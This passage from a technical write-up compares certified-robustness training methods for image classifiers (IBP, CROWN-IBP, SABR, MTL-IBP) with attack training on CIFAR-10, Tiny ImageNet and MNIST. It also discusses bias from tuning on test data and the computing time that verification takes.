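Certified accuracy at this radius has improved little since 2021, when IBP with Shi and colleagues' improvements reached 34.97%. The best network in Kaulen and colleagues' search reached 35.74%. Tuning IBP alone produced a network with 35.09% certified accuracy and 52.59% clean accuracy, the latter 3.7 points higher than the 2021 network's. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the results of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are so close that Kaulen and colleagues suspect a limit on what training with boxes can achieve there.

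The search also shows that CTBench, though built to compare methods fairly, tuned SABR badly. In CTBench, SABR reaches 30.58% clean and 20.96% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, well behind MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues' best-certified SABR network reaches 40.61% and 28.86%, and MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.8. CTBench had mostly kept SABR's published box size, 0.4 of the radius, and considered only larger values, while the better network uses 0.002.

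Kaulen and colleagues retrained published settings in their own library, CTRAIN, to rule out a difference in code as the cause of the improvement. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.04% clean accuracy, compared with the published 80.11%, and IBP reached 67.35%, compared with 66.84%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the search.

The fronts are somewhat uncertain because the search trained each combination of settings only once, so a lucky run could put a network on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds at 2/255, some were no longer on it. The quick bounds also did not always rank networks in the same order as α,β-CROWN. On a scale where 1 means identical order, agreement was 1.00 for IBP at 8/255 but 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, so the search may have missed good MTL-IBP networks.

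A smaller experiment compared architectures, which is relevant to users who can't choose theirs. At 2/255, a wider CNN7 gave the strongest results overall, but some standard CNN7 networks and a few shallower CNN5 networks also reached the fronts. This experiment's time limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured small networks.

### Current results beside attack training

The table gives CTBench's results and, for each method, the network with the highest certified accuracy in Kaulen and colleagues' search. EDAC is the stronger of CTBench's two attack-training methods. All the networks are versions of CNN7.

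| Data and radius | Training | Clean, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Under attack, CTBench | Clean, Pareto search | Certified, Pareto search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 79.90% | 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 79.10% | 64.61% |
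| | EDAC (attacks) | 89.18% | about 0% | 72.42% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 32.77% | 49.73% | 34.78% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 51.87% | 35.74% |
| | EDAC (attacks) | 78.95% | about 0% | 42.48% | – | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 19.84% | 31.92% | 21.82% |
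| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 22.31% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 21.16% | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| | EDAC (attacks) | 46.79% | about 0% | 33.16% | – | – |

CROWN-IBP's large improvement at 2/255 may not be due to tuning alone. CTBench used loss fusion throughout, while Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it.

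Certified training gives much lower clean accuracy than attack training. In CTBench, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 10.4 points below EDAC's at 2/255 and 24.7 points below at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack is also lower, by 4.7 and 6.5 points. In return, the user gets a proof of robustness for most of the images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. As with the PGD-trained network, EDAC's "about 0%" comes from only ten test images, so it doesn't show that the network is fragile.

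Mao and colleagues point out that at 8/255 some certified networks do better under attack than their PGD-trained network. SABR reaches 36.11% and PGD 35.93%. This reflects the weakness of the PGD network more than the strength of certified training. The PGD network is a CNN7 with over ten million parameters, roughly as many as the PreActResNet-18 that reached 43.21% on RobustBench after single-step training. EDAC also does much better than PGD on CNN7. Attack training remains ahead at this radius when the user doesn't need a proof.

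On an easier task, guaranteeing robustness barely lowers accuracy. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS has a clean accuracy of 99.16% and a certified accuracy of 98.52%, while EDAC has a clean accuracy of 99.58% and an accuracy under attack of 98.95%.

### Test-set tuning and verification time

The accuracies in the table are probably somewhat too high, because both teams tuned their settings on the same test images they report results for. Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by repeating the search with a validation set made from 20% of the training data. At 2/255, every resulting front was worse than the one tuned on test data, and at 8/255 nearly all were. They conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these networks do on new images. However, they don't mention retraining on the full training set. If they didn't retrain, the smaller training set would explain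 part of the drop.

Verification used more computing time than training in some of these experiments. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verifying the front took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged. For SABR, the time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures show a six- to sevenfold reduction. On Tiny ImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was enough and roughly halved the time.

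The 1,311 hours cover ten networks with 10,000 test images each, so one network took about 131 hours on one H100 GPU. With the shorter limit it took 21 hours, and a sample of 1,000 images would take about two. The longer limit proves robustness for a few more images, so it makes sense to compare candidates with the short limit and use the long one for the final network. Cutting the search is riskier, because with 50 trials per seed instead of 100, the area covered by the fronts was up to 8% smaller. The largest loss was for SABR on Tiny ImageNet.
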